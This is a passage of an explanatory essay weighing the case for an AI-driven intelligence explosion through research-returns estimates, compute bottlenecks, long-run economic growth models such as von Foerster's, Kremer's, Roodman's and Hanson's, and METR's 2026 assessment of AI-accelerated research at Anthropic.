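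Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) produced the last row by retraining old model designs with and without particular innovations. Of the 6,930-fold improvement between 2012 and 2023 that they could explain, all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes that help more at larger scales. If that is right, much of the past progress in algorithms accompanied ever larger training runs, and AI researchers working on fixed hardware might not be able to repeat it.

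Chan and colleagues, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, used Ho and Whitfill's central values for r, 1.2 to 1.9. They calculated that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed it, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation. Progress that takes a year today would then take about five weeks.

The value of r would have to stay there while efficiency improved greatly. In the simple equation, a tenfold rise in the growth rate takes about seven doublings of efficiency at r = 1.9, or a 130-fold improvement. At r = 1.2 it takes twenty doublings, or a millionfold improvement, and nobody knows whether AI software can still improve that much. Davidson and Houlden's overall guess was more cautious. They gave about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would fit more than three years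 of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20 per cent chance that it would fit in more than ten.

### Experiments need computing power

AI systems that do research would still have to test their ideas, and tests need chips. If a lab had a million AI researchers but no more hardware than before, their ideas might have to wait for machines to become free. This is the main objection to the claim that software alone could drive an explosion in AI progress.

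Its force depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Suppose first that it can't, and that 10 per cent of the time a research project takes goes on experiments that nobody can speed up. If AI makes everything else *s* times as fast, a project that used to take one year takes

0.1 + 0.9 ÷ *s*

years. When *s* is 10, the project takes 0.19 years, so research is 5.3 times as fast. When *s* is 100, it is 9.2 times as fast. Even if the rest of the work took no time at all, the experiments would still take a tenth of a year, so research can speed up at most tenfold. If experiments took half the time, the limit would be twofold.

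Such a limit caps the speed-up and also stops the explosion. Once research effort can no longer rise, R in the equation is fixed again, and growth slows as ideas get harder to find.

If people must still do 10 per cent of research tasks, the maximum speed-up is tenfold only if research needs its ingredients in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's central assumption, applied to research tasks that only people can do, allows labs to manage with somewhat less of the slow work by doing more of the fast work. The maximum speed-up is then about 370-fold, and a lab would take much longer to reach it.

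Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution. Here it is the percentage by which a lab increases its computing power per researcher when wages rise 1 per cent relative to the price of computing. If the elasticity is above 1, researchers and computing are substitutes, and enough extra thinking can make up for a fixed number of chips. If it is below 1, they are complements, and the number of chips eventually limits progress however much thinking is added.

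Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the elasticity of substitution between researchers and computing power from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The two ways they measured computing power gave opposite results. When they used total calculations, the elasticity was 2.58, which makes an intelligence explosion plausible. When they used the number of experiments a lab could run at close to the scale of the largest models, it was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

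Both answers come from the same history. Calculations became much cheaper relative to wages, and labs bought far more of them per employee, which looks like substitution of computing for labor. But the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive relative to wages, and labs still spent a growing share of their money on computing, which suggests they couldn't do without it.

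Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for most labs' research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of large experiments and could badly distort the second estimate. The first estimate is also less stable than they suggest. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold.

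Suppose the elasticity is exactly 1, a middle case, and computing power and thinking each account for half of research effort. With fixed hardware, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises effort by only 41 per cent. Under these conditions, growth accelerates only if r is above 2, which is higher than any of the central estimates.

The estimates would also fall, because labs' computing power was growing while they made their past discoveries. If it grew 4.5-fold a year, about as fast as the training runs Epoch AI measured in 2024, total research effort grew about 3.3-fold a year instead of 2.4-fold, and Tadepalli's r would drop from 1.07 to about 0.8. In this middle case, an explosion on fixed hardware looks unlikely, though labs are still adding hardware quickly.

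Defenders reply that AI could learn to get more from small experiments. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones. But this ability would have to keep improving to remove the bottleneck, because even a lab that could learn as much from a thousandth of the computing power would eventually run out of it. Chan and colleagues think more research could plausibly achieve this, but they call the evidence mixed and say settling the question will require more data.

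### Naam's case that the loop is too weak

The technologist Ramez Naam accepts that AI is already helping to improve itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he estimated that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expects AI to keep improving very quickly by the standards of almost any other technology, but without a sudden jump to superintelligence.

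This figure can be read in terms of how much further improvement each improvement leads to. In a loop that just sustains itself, a 1 per cent gain leads to another 1 per cent gain. In a loop 5 times weaker, it leads to a gain of 0.2 per cent, then 0.04 per cent, and so on, for a total of 1.25 per cent including the original gain. At 10 times weaker, the total is 1.11 per cent. On this reading, AI's help is valuable but not explosive, adding between 11 and 25 per cent to the progress people and new hardware would have made anyway.

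*Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) summarises Naam's reasons. AI can automate only short stretches of the research process, according to OpenAI's data. Each increase in capability should bring a smaller speed-up than the last, and keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power. Progress also shows no sign of accelerating. In a later article, Naam argued that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. If so, a million AI researchers may be equivalent to far fewer than a million human ones.

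The second and third reasons don't settle the matter by themselves. Every model discussed here already includes the assumption that ideas get harder to find, and any β above 0 means that steady progress takes exponentially more effort. An explosion is impossible only if β is above 1, or above a lower threshold when computing power is scarce. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the last, which makes an explosion less likely but doesn't show which side of the threshold AI is on.

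The first reason is stronger as a description of 2026 than as a prediction. Naam measured a loop in which people still do much of the work, and the loop should strengthen as AI does more of it. Chan and colleagues agree that the productivity gains hadn't reached the threshold by September 2026, but think the gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. METR has since reported that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Naam acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be doing the same.

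The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI research is the kind of work AI learns quickly. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) compares AI research with mathematics, where AI improved very fast because it could check its answers. One critic objected that much of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measurements that a model can't cheat on.

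Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answered that good measurements already exist. Researchers can test how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. Methods developed for a narrow purpose have also proved widely useful. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, began as a way to improve translation. Patel's study of models from 2019 to 2026 found that better data explained more of the progress in initial training than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because researchers filtered it better and generated more of it artificially, tasks that AI could take over.

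This is a good answer to the claim that AI can't learn to do the research. It is a weaker answer to the objection about computing power, since checking whether an idea works in a large model may still require training one.

### Didn't printing and computers speed up invention too?

A historian might object that inventions have always helped people to invent. Printing spread discoveries, industrial laboratories organised research, and computers took over calculation. Feedback loops are not new either, since better chips help engineers to design better chips. None of these caused an explosion, and AI could be another invention of the same kind.

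In the equation, r = 1.2 means that a doubling of the technology makes further progress 78 per cent harder. To keep growth steady with the same number of researchers, the doubling must also raise their combined output by 78 per cent. If it raises output by 20 per cent, growth slows by about a third. Past tools evidently fell short, because societies had to keep adding researchers to maintain the same growth. AI that does all the research on fixed hardware would raise output by 100 per cent, provided that experiments weren't a bottleneck. The objection is right that people have long used technology to improve technology, but AI could strengthen that feedback enough for growth to speed up.

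AI might be that much stronger because improving it would also add researchers. Better chip-design software makes each engineer more productive, but it doesn't create more engineers. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI is as good as human experts and costs about as much to run as today's models. Leading companies employ thousands. If efficiency then kept improving 2.5-fold a year, this workforce would grow 100-fold in five years. The number of US researchers took seven decades to grow that much.

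Having many researchers doesn't guarantee much good research, though. Tadepalli points out that the standard equation implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible. In his own model, AI must both get cheaper to run and become able to do more research tasks, and neither kind of progress can replace the other.

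Because of that second condition, AI would be no different from earlier tools if people remained necessary. Computers made arithmetic billions of times cheaper without making science billions of times faster, because people still had to choose the questions, build the equipment and interpret the results. If people always had to do 10 per cent of AI research, and nothing else could take its place, the tenfold limit would apply however many AI researchers a lab could run. At the recent rate of hiring, labs' staff would grow tenfold in less than three years anyway. Once AI had provided that tenfold increase, it would be a very good research tool, but further progress would again depend on the supply of people.

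An explosion doesn't require full automation, however. If the share of work that needs people falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, the strict limit on the gain from automation rises from tenfold to a hundredfold. Growth can keep accelerating if that share shrinks fast enough.

Tadepalli estimated how fast it is shrinking by combining METR's time horizons with the spread of task lengths in METR's tests. His central result was 3.45 on a scale where anything above 1 is enough, compared with 1.07 for efficiency. He drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both conditions held in 49 per cent of the draws. He cautions that this figure isn't the probability of an explosion. His model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, which would make one less likely, and AI with better judgement than any human about which research to pursue, which would make one more likely.

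The figure of 3.45 depends on AI doing as well in real research as in tests. METR's horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. With Tadepalli's other central values unchanged, the condition would fail if horizons in real research took more than about fifteen months to double. Naam's other article, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, suggested that OpenAI's internal horizon was growing much more slowly than projected, but that comparison covered only a few months.

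## Does long-run economic growth point to another acceleration?

In November 1960 the journal Science published a formula that projected world population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. About 8.3 billion people were alive that day. The formula is still relevant to the argument about AI because it describes a loop in which growth speeds up further growth, and economists have since found signs of the same loop in the history of the whole economy. If growth has been speeding up for thousands of years, another acceleration might be likely regardless of what one thinks of AI.

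### The population formula of 1960

Biologists usually assume that a population grows more slowly as it becomes crowded. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers follow an S-shaped curve and level off. In *Doomsday*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) suggested that people are different because they can communicate and work together against nature. A larger population might then be better at producing food and avoiding hazards, so its growth rate would rise with its size.

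To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population between the time of Christ and 1958. The formula that fitted best was

N = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. Because the exponent is so close to 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. That gives about 1.8 billion people with 100 years left and 3.6 billion with 50 years left. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and in mid-November 2026 the formula divides by zero.

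The estimates differed from the curve by only about 7 per cent on average. Von Foerster and colleagues also calculated how closely earlier rulers could have predicted the date from the population figures of their time. Charlemagne would have come within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I within 110 and Napoleon within 30.

The table compares the formula with what happened. The dates for one, two and four billion people come from TechSpot's *A 1960 paper said human population would go infinite next month* (2026), and the later populations are rounded from United Nations estimates.

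| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | 1 |
| 1925 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2022 | 37 | 8.0 |
| 2026 | 205 | 8.3 |

*Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming*, by the mathematician Brad Willms, points out that in 1994, halfway between the paper and its doomsday, there were still slightly more people than the formula predicted. By then the formula had already failed to predict the growth rate. According to *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, by the economist David Roodman (2020), population growth peaked at 2.1 per cent a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half. The formula required only 1.7 per cent in 1968 but more than 12 per cent by 2019. Because the population had been growing faster than the formula required, the predicted total took about 25 years to catch up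 with the actual one, and anyone who checked only the total would have missed the change until then.

Food didn't run out. Instead, people began to have fewer children than they could feed, a change known as the demographic transition. By the 1980s, birth rates in rich countries were too low to replace the population. IFLScience's *Has The World Already Dropped Below Replacement Fertility Rate* (2026) reports an analysis that found the world as a whole had probably fallen below replacement by 2026, for the first time. DeGeurin's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) notes that demographers in dozens of countries who once worried about overpopulation now worry about falling birth rates.

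Heinz von Foerster probably wouldn't have been surprised. He was a physicist and a leading figure in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves. The 1960 paper called for a "peoplo-stat", which would hold the population steady as a thermostat holds a temperature, by reducing the average family to just over two children. Average family size has since fallen to roughly that level, mostly by choice. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation*, the complex-systems researcher Luis Rocha (2026), who discussed the paper with von Foerster, describes the doomsday date, which was von Foerster's birthday, as tongue in cheek. Rocha says the paper's larger point was that past data can't be used to predict a system that adapts.

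### More people, more ideas

The 1960 paper gave only a loose reason why growth would rise with population. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise one with two steps.

The argument starts from the fact that any number of farmers can use the idea of a plough at once, unlike the plough itself. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something useful, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can benefit from all of them. Technology therefore improves at a rate proportional to the number of people.

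The second step concerns food. For most of history, when better technology produced more food, more children survived, until people were about as poor as before. Population therefore grew about as fast as technology allowed. Putting the two steps together gives

growth rate of N = c × N

where c is a constant. Suppose that 100 million people multiply at 0.05 per cent a year, which would double their number in about 1,400 years. At 200 million they would multiply at 0.1 per cent and double in 700 years, and at a billion they would need only 140 years. This is almost exactly the curve that von Foerster and colleagues fitted.

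Kremer found that the pattern roughly held for population estimates going back a million years. As separate evidence, he compared populations that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, the Old World, which had the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The few people on tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the Australian mainland, had died out. The theory predicts this order, but five cases are very few, and the regions also differed in crops, animals and climate.

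Recent history fits less well. TechSpot reports that adding United Nations data up to 2023 weakens the link between the population's size and its growth rate. The added years are a tiny part of a million-year record, but they affect the result considerably because populations were by far the largest then.

### Roodman's model of the world economy

Birth rates fell, but the economy kept growing, so population may be the wrong thing to measure. Roodman studied gross world product, the value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. In 1990 dollars, his figures rise from $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, when perhaps 4 million people lived on the equivalent of about $400 a year each, to $73.6 trillion in 2019. Without its random part, his model is

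growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

where Y is gross world product and s is a constant. The exponent B measures how strongly growth responds to size. If B is 0, the growth rate never changes and growth is exponential. If B is 1, the growth rate doubles whenever the economy doubles, as in Kremer's equation. Roodman estimated B at about 0.55.

With a B of 0.55, each doubling of the economy multiplies its growth rate by 2^0.55, or 1.46. The next doubling therefore takes 1 ÷ 1.46, or about 68 per cent, as long as the last. If the first takes 20 years, the second takes 13.7, the third 9.3 and the fourth 6.4. The doublings never stop, but the total time they take is finite:

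20 ÷ (1 − 0.683) ≈ 63 years

The first ten doublings, which make the economy about a thousand times as large, take nearly 62 of those years. All the remaining growth, up to infinity, happens in the last 17 months. The next table shows how much this timing depends on B when the first doubling takes 20 years.

| B | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to infinity |
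|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 200 years | never |
| 0.1 | 93% | 149 years | 299 years |
| 0.25 | 84% | 103 years | 126 years |
| 0.55 | 68% | 62 years | 63 years |
| 1 | 50% | 40 years | 40 years |

Real economies also suffer plagues, wars and financial crises, and these setbacks have lasting effects if growth depends on size. Roodman therefore added random shocks to the model. A plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, and an early breakthrough speeds it up. When he simulated many alternative histories starting in 10,000 BCE, the timing of modern growth was largely a matter of luck. The economy exploded before 3000 BCE in one history and still hadn't done so by 5000 CE in others. The median date was 1527.

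In simulations starting from the actual economy of 2019, the median date for output to reach infinity was 2047. The 95 per cent range is 16 years either side, which covers uncertainty in estimating the model but not the possibility that the model is wrong. Roodman had hoped that random shocks would make infinity avoidable, but within the model the chance of never reaching it was still only about 1 in 10^69.

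The model also fits the past two centuries poorly. When Roodman fitted it only to data from before 1820 and simulated growth up to that year, actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also surprisingly high, even after he added the intervening data. The four most recent output figures, all since 1990, were surprisingly low. He concluded that nineteenth-century growth had departed from the earlier pattern, and that recent growth had been slower and steadier than the model implied.

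That recent shortfall delays the projected date. In the smooth version of the equation, reaching infinity in 2047 requires growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019. The world economy doubled between 2000 and 2019, which is only about 3.7 per cent a year. If it then grew by about 3 per cent a year until 2026, restarting the same equation from the economy's new size would move the date to about 2051. Infinity would then be 25 years away, compared with 28 years away in 2019.

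Still, the model has an economic rationale beyond its fit to the data, which Roodman illustrated with a simplified economy. It starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. If the first three double, output doubles, as if there were a second copy of the economy. If technology doubles too, each copy becomes twice as productive, so output quadruples. With four times as much to invest, the economy then triples every input, and output rises ninefold. Economists usually avoid this runaway growth in their models by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, however much people invest in it. Roodman considers that assumption unrealistic, because richer societies spend more on research.

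He doesn't expect an infinite economy either. People take time to adopt inventions, and even a short delay rules out infinity, though not enormous growth. When he added natural resources that the economy could use up, one simulation grew explosively and then collapsed. He takes the infinities as a sign that the human economy is unstable in the long run and could shoot up or crash.

### Hanson's series of eras

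Robin Hanson instead saw steady growth within each era and an abrupt jump from each era to the next. He put the doubling time of the economy at about 230,000 years for hunters, 860 for farmers and 15 for industry. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998) models two million years of world output by combining three exponential curves, one for each era. A faster kind of economy begins as a tiny part of the total, so it hardly affects overall growth until it is large, and then overall growth rises quickly to the new rate.

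Hanson's model of separate growth eras explains the past century better than Roodman's smooth curve does, because growth within an era is steady in Hanson's model. But the model gives no reason to expect steady growth to last. By Hanson's figures, the hunting era lasted about nine doublings. If the industrial era began to dominate the world economy around 1900 and also lasts nine doublings of 15 years, it will end in the mid-2030s. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* quotes Hanson's conclusion that a "very dramatic change within the next century" is hard to rule out if new transitions resemble the old ones.

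The speed of the next era is much less certain. In *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a short message announcing the work, Hanson expected a doubling time between one month and four years, possibly within the next fifty years or so. His 2000 revision put the doubling time at days or weeks, and his 2008 article put it at a week to a month. An economy that doubles every four years grows by 19 per cent a year, about five times as fast as the world economy grew between 2000 and 2019. One that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year. Hanson was extrapolating from only two transitions, so small changes in how he measured them had large effects on his estimate of the third.

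Hanson's fifty years would end in about 2048, a year after Roodman's median date. That one-year gap overstates their agreement, because Hanson gave only a rough period and Roodman's range runs from 2031 to 2063. Their models also predict different growth before then. In Roodman's model the growth rate should already be rising, while in Hanson's it could stay at a few per cent a year until shortly before the jump.

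### Can ancient data show an acceleration?

In 2020 Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford University, questioned whether the historical record shows smooth acceleration. His first objection was that the ancient figures are too uncertain to tell. Rome and China held censuses, but scholars estimate the population of most of the premodern world from scattered archaeological remains and assumptions about how people farmed.

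Modest errors in population totals can make estimates of growth badly wrong. Suppose that 200 million people were alive in the year 1 and 300 million in the year 1000. The population then grew by 0.04 per cent a year. If the year 1 figure should have been 400 million, the population shrank by 0.03 per cent a year. If it should have been 100 million, the population grew almost three times as fast as the original figures imply. Errors of that size are plausible for the year 1. The reasoning also risks being circular, because scholars who assume that better tools supported more people will produce figures in which technology and population rise together, the pattern Kremer was looking for.

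Leaving out the doubtful figures would remove some evidence for smooth acceleration, which would help Garfinkel's side. But it would also remove some evidence against it, because growth in the first millennium seems to have been slow for the size of the population.

Garfinkel's second objection was that a smooth curve fits no better than a single step. The economy might have grown slowly and irregularly until the Industrial Revolution, then moved to a much higher growth rate and stayed there. He said that Kremer's main statistical result showed only that population growth had increased, which everyone already knew.

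Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether B was 1, which would make the growth rate proportional to size. But growth accelerates whenever B is above 0, so at 0.55 or even 0.1 the curve still reaches infinity, only later. He also objected that Garfinkel hadn't specified how large and how regular the errors around each curve should be. Without that, any curve can fit, because one can attribute every discrepancy to error. Kremer had at least checked whether his errors looked random.

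Roodman is right that acceleration requires only a positive B, but a single jump in the growth rate would also produce a positive B. Suppose the economy grew by 0.05 per cent a year before the Industrial Revolution and 3 per cent a year afterwards, and was typically 100 times as large in the second period. The growth rate rose 60-fold while size rose 100-fold, which gives a B of about 0.9, even though growth never accelerated within either period. A positive B for the whole of history therefore can't distinguish a feedback loop that is still operating from a change that happened once.

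To tell them apart, we would need to know whether the growth rate rose with the size of the economy within each period. The data before 1700 are too poor to show this. The growth rate did rise from the eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, more gradually than in a literal single step. It hasn't risen since, although the economy has become many times larger.

Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in bursts, and he gave significant weight to the possibility that all the bursts are over. *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), a short blog post, argues that the singularity was the Industrial Revolution, which made technology unpredictable and transformed human life, and that it was over by the end of 1918. But Roodman also pointed out that if Hanson's pattern of bursts continued, the burst after the next one could follow it within days, which again leads to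 a singularity.

### Did falling birth rates break the loop?

In *1960* (2019), an essay on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander accepts the loop and explains why it stopped. In the past, a richer society could feed more people, and some of those people invented things that made it richer still. Once parents chose to have smaller families, extra wealth no longer produced extra inventors. Alexander concluded that this had "cancelled" the singularity in about 1960. He wrote that "tractors can't invent things", so machines could keep output growing by replacing workers but could not make up for the missing inventors.

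Alexander called his essay very speculative and credited most of its good ideas to the AI researcher Paul Christiano. He argued that the Industrial Revolution was not a break in the long-run trend. In his account, technology began to improve faster than people could have children, so the gains went into higher incomes instead of larger populations. Roodman's tests count against the claim that there was no break, since output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was well above what earlier history implied.

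The timing of his main argument is roughly right. Population growth kept rising until 1968, but eight years hardly matter over such a long history. The bigger problem is that the loop seems to have broken in two places. World population has almost tripled since 1960, so on Kremer's simple equation, technology should now be improving almost three times as fast, but it isn't. Bloom and colleagues found that US research effort grew even faster than population without producing faster growth. A shortage of people can't explain that, so ideas must also have become harder to find.

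A new study of the past 70 years by the economist Andrew Scott and his co-authors found that lower birth rates have not reduced GDP, according to Straus in *Andrew Scott on Baby Busts and Growth Booms*. In its summary of the study, the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative emphasises that technology and investment can respond to demographic change. The study is good evidence against the idea that ageing countries must become poorer, but weaker evidence against the loop Alexander describes, because a country with few children can still use inventions made elsewhere. Kremer's mechanism depends on how many people in the whole world are producing ideas, and world population grew throughout those 70 years.

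Alexander thought AI could restore the link between wealth and the number of researchers. A society that can't turn money into more human researchers might be able to spend it on chips that run artificial ones. Those researchers would improve technology, which would make society richer and pay for more chips. They wouldn't have to be much cleverer than people. They also wouldn't need twenty years to grow up, and companies could build them as fast as money and factories allowed, whereas the human population has never grown by much more than 2 per cent a year.

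In Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth*, Tom Davidson reached a similar conclusion from standard growth models. If machines can replace workers very effectively, the models typically predict explosive growth, which he defined as more than 30 per cent a year. More capital produces more output, which is reinvested in more capital, and the number of available workers no longer limits growth.

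Adding researchers would fix only one of the two breaks. Ideas also get harder to find, so the supply of AI researchers would have to grow fast enough to outpace that difficulty, which is the condition on r in the theory of AI research. AI would also have to do people's work across much of the economy; otherwise, the tasks it couldn't do would limit growth. A chart of world output since 10,000 BCE can't show whether AI will meet either condition, because every researcher in that period was human.

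### Is extrapolating the loop the same mistake?

Treating 2026 or 2047 as a forecast would repeat the Boeing engineer's first mistake, which was to extend one curve as if nothing could slow the improvement. It would also be a bolder assumption, because the engineer expected aircraft to keep improving at the same rate, while the hyperbolic curve requires the rate to keep rising. G. Harry Stine made this mistake when he expected near-infinite speeds by 1982.

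The growth models differ in other respects. They cover thousands of years and many technologies, so they don't give too much weight to whichever invention is in fashion. Unlike Stine's curves, they also include a cause, and one can check whether it still operates. The population formula relied on people having as many children as they could support. Alexander's own figures suggest that Britain had left the accelerating path by about 1900, after its birth rate fell. Someone in 1960 who asked what kept the loop going could therefore have found a good reason to expect it to stop, just as supersonic enthusiasts could have learned that the aircraft would be too expensive.

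"Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026" proposed that people limit the size of their families, which would make its population forecast false. TechSpot notes that conventional demographic forecasts repeatedly underestimated population growth in the 1960s and 1970s, while the paper's hyperbolic curve stayed close to the actual figures. Someone who dismissed the curve as absurd from the start would have been right about 2026 but might have been badly wrong about the population in 1975.

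This partly supports both sides of the argument about AI. A curve heading for infinity can predict well for decades, so its impossible end point is no reason to ignore it in the short run. But a close fit can also hide that the cause has stopped operating, as it did for population between 1968 and the 1990s. TechSpot draws the parallel with AI, where the issue is how long the conditions behind today's growth will last. The individual links in the research loop are better evidence of that than the shape of the overall trend.

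### What history supports without a separate case for AI

Growth has become much faster over the long run, even if nobody can say exactly when or how smoothly it sped up. Davidson argues that this alone justifies giving some probability to another acceleration, because people who don't understand why growth changed before can't be sure it won't change again. It is hard to decide how much probability to give it.

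One rough way to estimate the chance of another acceleration is to count past ones. Hanson's record contains two, farming and industry, in about two million years. If the chance depends on how many years pass, it is about 0.01 per cent for the next century. If it depends instead on how much the economy grows, we can count doublings of world output. Output doubled about nine times in the hunting era and about fifteen times between 10,000 BCE and 2019, so there were two accelerations in roughly 25 doublings. At one doubling every twenty years, the next century would contain five, giving a chance of about one in three. The chance for the next decade would be about 4 per cent.

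The second calculation makes more sense if new ideas come from economic activity, because a modern year produces far more new ideas than a Stone Age year did. But two events are very little evidence, and the exact 95 per cent interval for the probability over the next century runs from about 5 to 76 per cent. The 4 per cent for the next decade is close to the figures Davidson obtained by treating human-level AI as an ambitious research goal, and is much too low to support a confident forecast of transformation by 2035.

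The growth models give less reason to expect another acceleration than this count does. In both Kremer's theory and Alexander's, new ideas come from people. Birth rates are now probably below replacement worldwide, and unless they recover, the population will eventually shrink. If ideas also keep getting harder to find, the same mechanism that once sped up growth would then slow it down. Another acceleration would require something other than people to take over inventing, and the case that AI can do so has to rest on evidence about AI.

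## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI can speed up AI research by helping its developers work faster, even if it doesn't design its successor alone. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic, a leading AI company, to find out how much AI was speeding up work there. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far that AI is helping to produce better AI.

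### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews with staff and examined internal data on test scores, the amount of computation used to train each model, staff numbers and AI use.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, which have a clear definition of success. It rests mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. The figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

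| Estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
| Index, Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| Index, other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Index, models from all developers | 1.4 times |

A speed of 1.9 means that Anthropic made progress in one year that would have taken nearly two at the old pace. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated what its models could do, which would make 1.9 too high. Or other developers may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make 1.4 misleading.

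METR guessed that AI causes most of the current acceleration in AI progress, perhaps 80 per cent. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, but thought that causes other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

Outsiders can't check the 80 per cent because Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR added that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement much more for the cause of the acceleration than for its size.

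METR's funding and disclosures are reasons to trust it. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models. METR also disclosed that one team member had turned down a job at Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

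*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team hadn't foreseen a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In August, Anthropic said in a public document that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document was less definite. The central estimate in that version was just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

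### AI assistance or a new way of training?

The best rival explanation comes from *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that the blogger nostalgebraist began in 2024. The index for the whole industry began to rise about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when companies started training models to reason step by step. Nearly all of that acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's models did not begin to improve about twice as fast until late 2025.

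Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI assistance, because the coding agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic might have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later. If AI assistance were the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, one might expect OpenAI, which also uses AI heavily, to have accelerated a second time, but nostalgebraist found only one doubling at each company.

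This argument is strong on how the acceleration started, and METR partly agrees with it, but it is weaker on why the faster pace has lasted. A new training method brings easy gains at first, but further gains take more and more research. AI assistance could therefore be sustaining an acceleration it didn't start. The evidence that might settle this is redacted.

Another possibility is that scores jumped once, when Anthropic introduced a larger family of models, called Mythos, in 2026. A bigger model can score higher without any change in the pace of research. In *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong user redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate fitted the data quite well, but a jump alone did not. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the public models could be explained by one step with no other change in pace, but that Anthropic's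 unreleased models rule this out.

There is fairly good public evidence that Anthropic sped up by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 2, but much weaker evidence on how much of that speedup AI caused.

### How much of the research does Claude lead?

Anthropic has also measured how much of its research its own model does. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposed an index based on a scale that the research group Epoch AI had devised. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance and collaboration to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises.

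The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the level.

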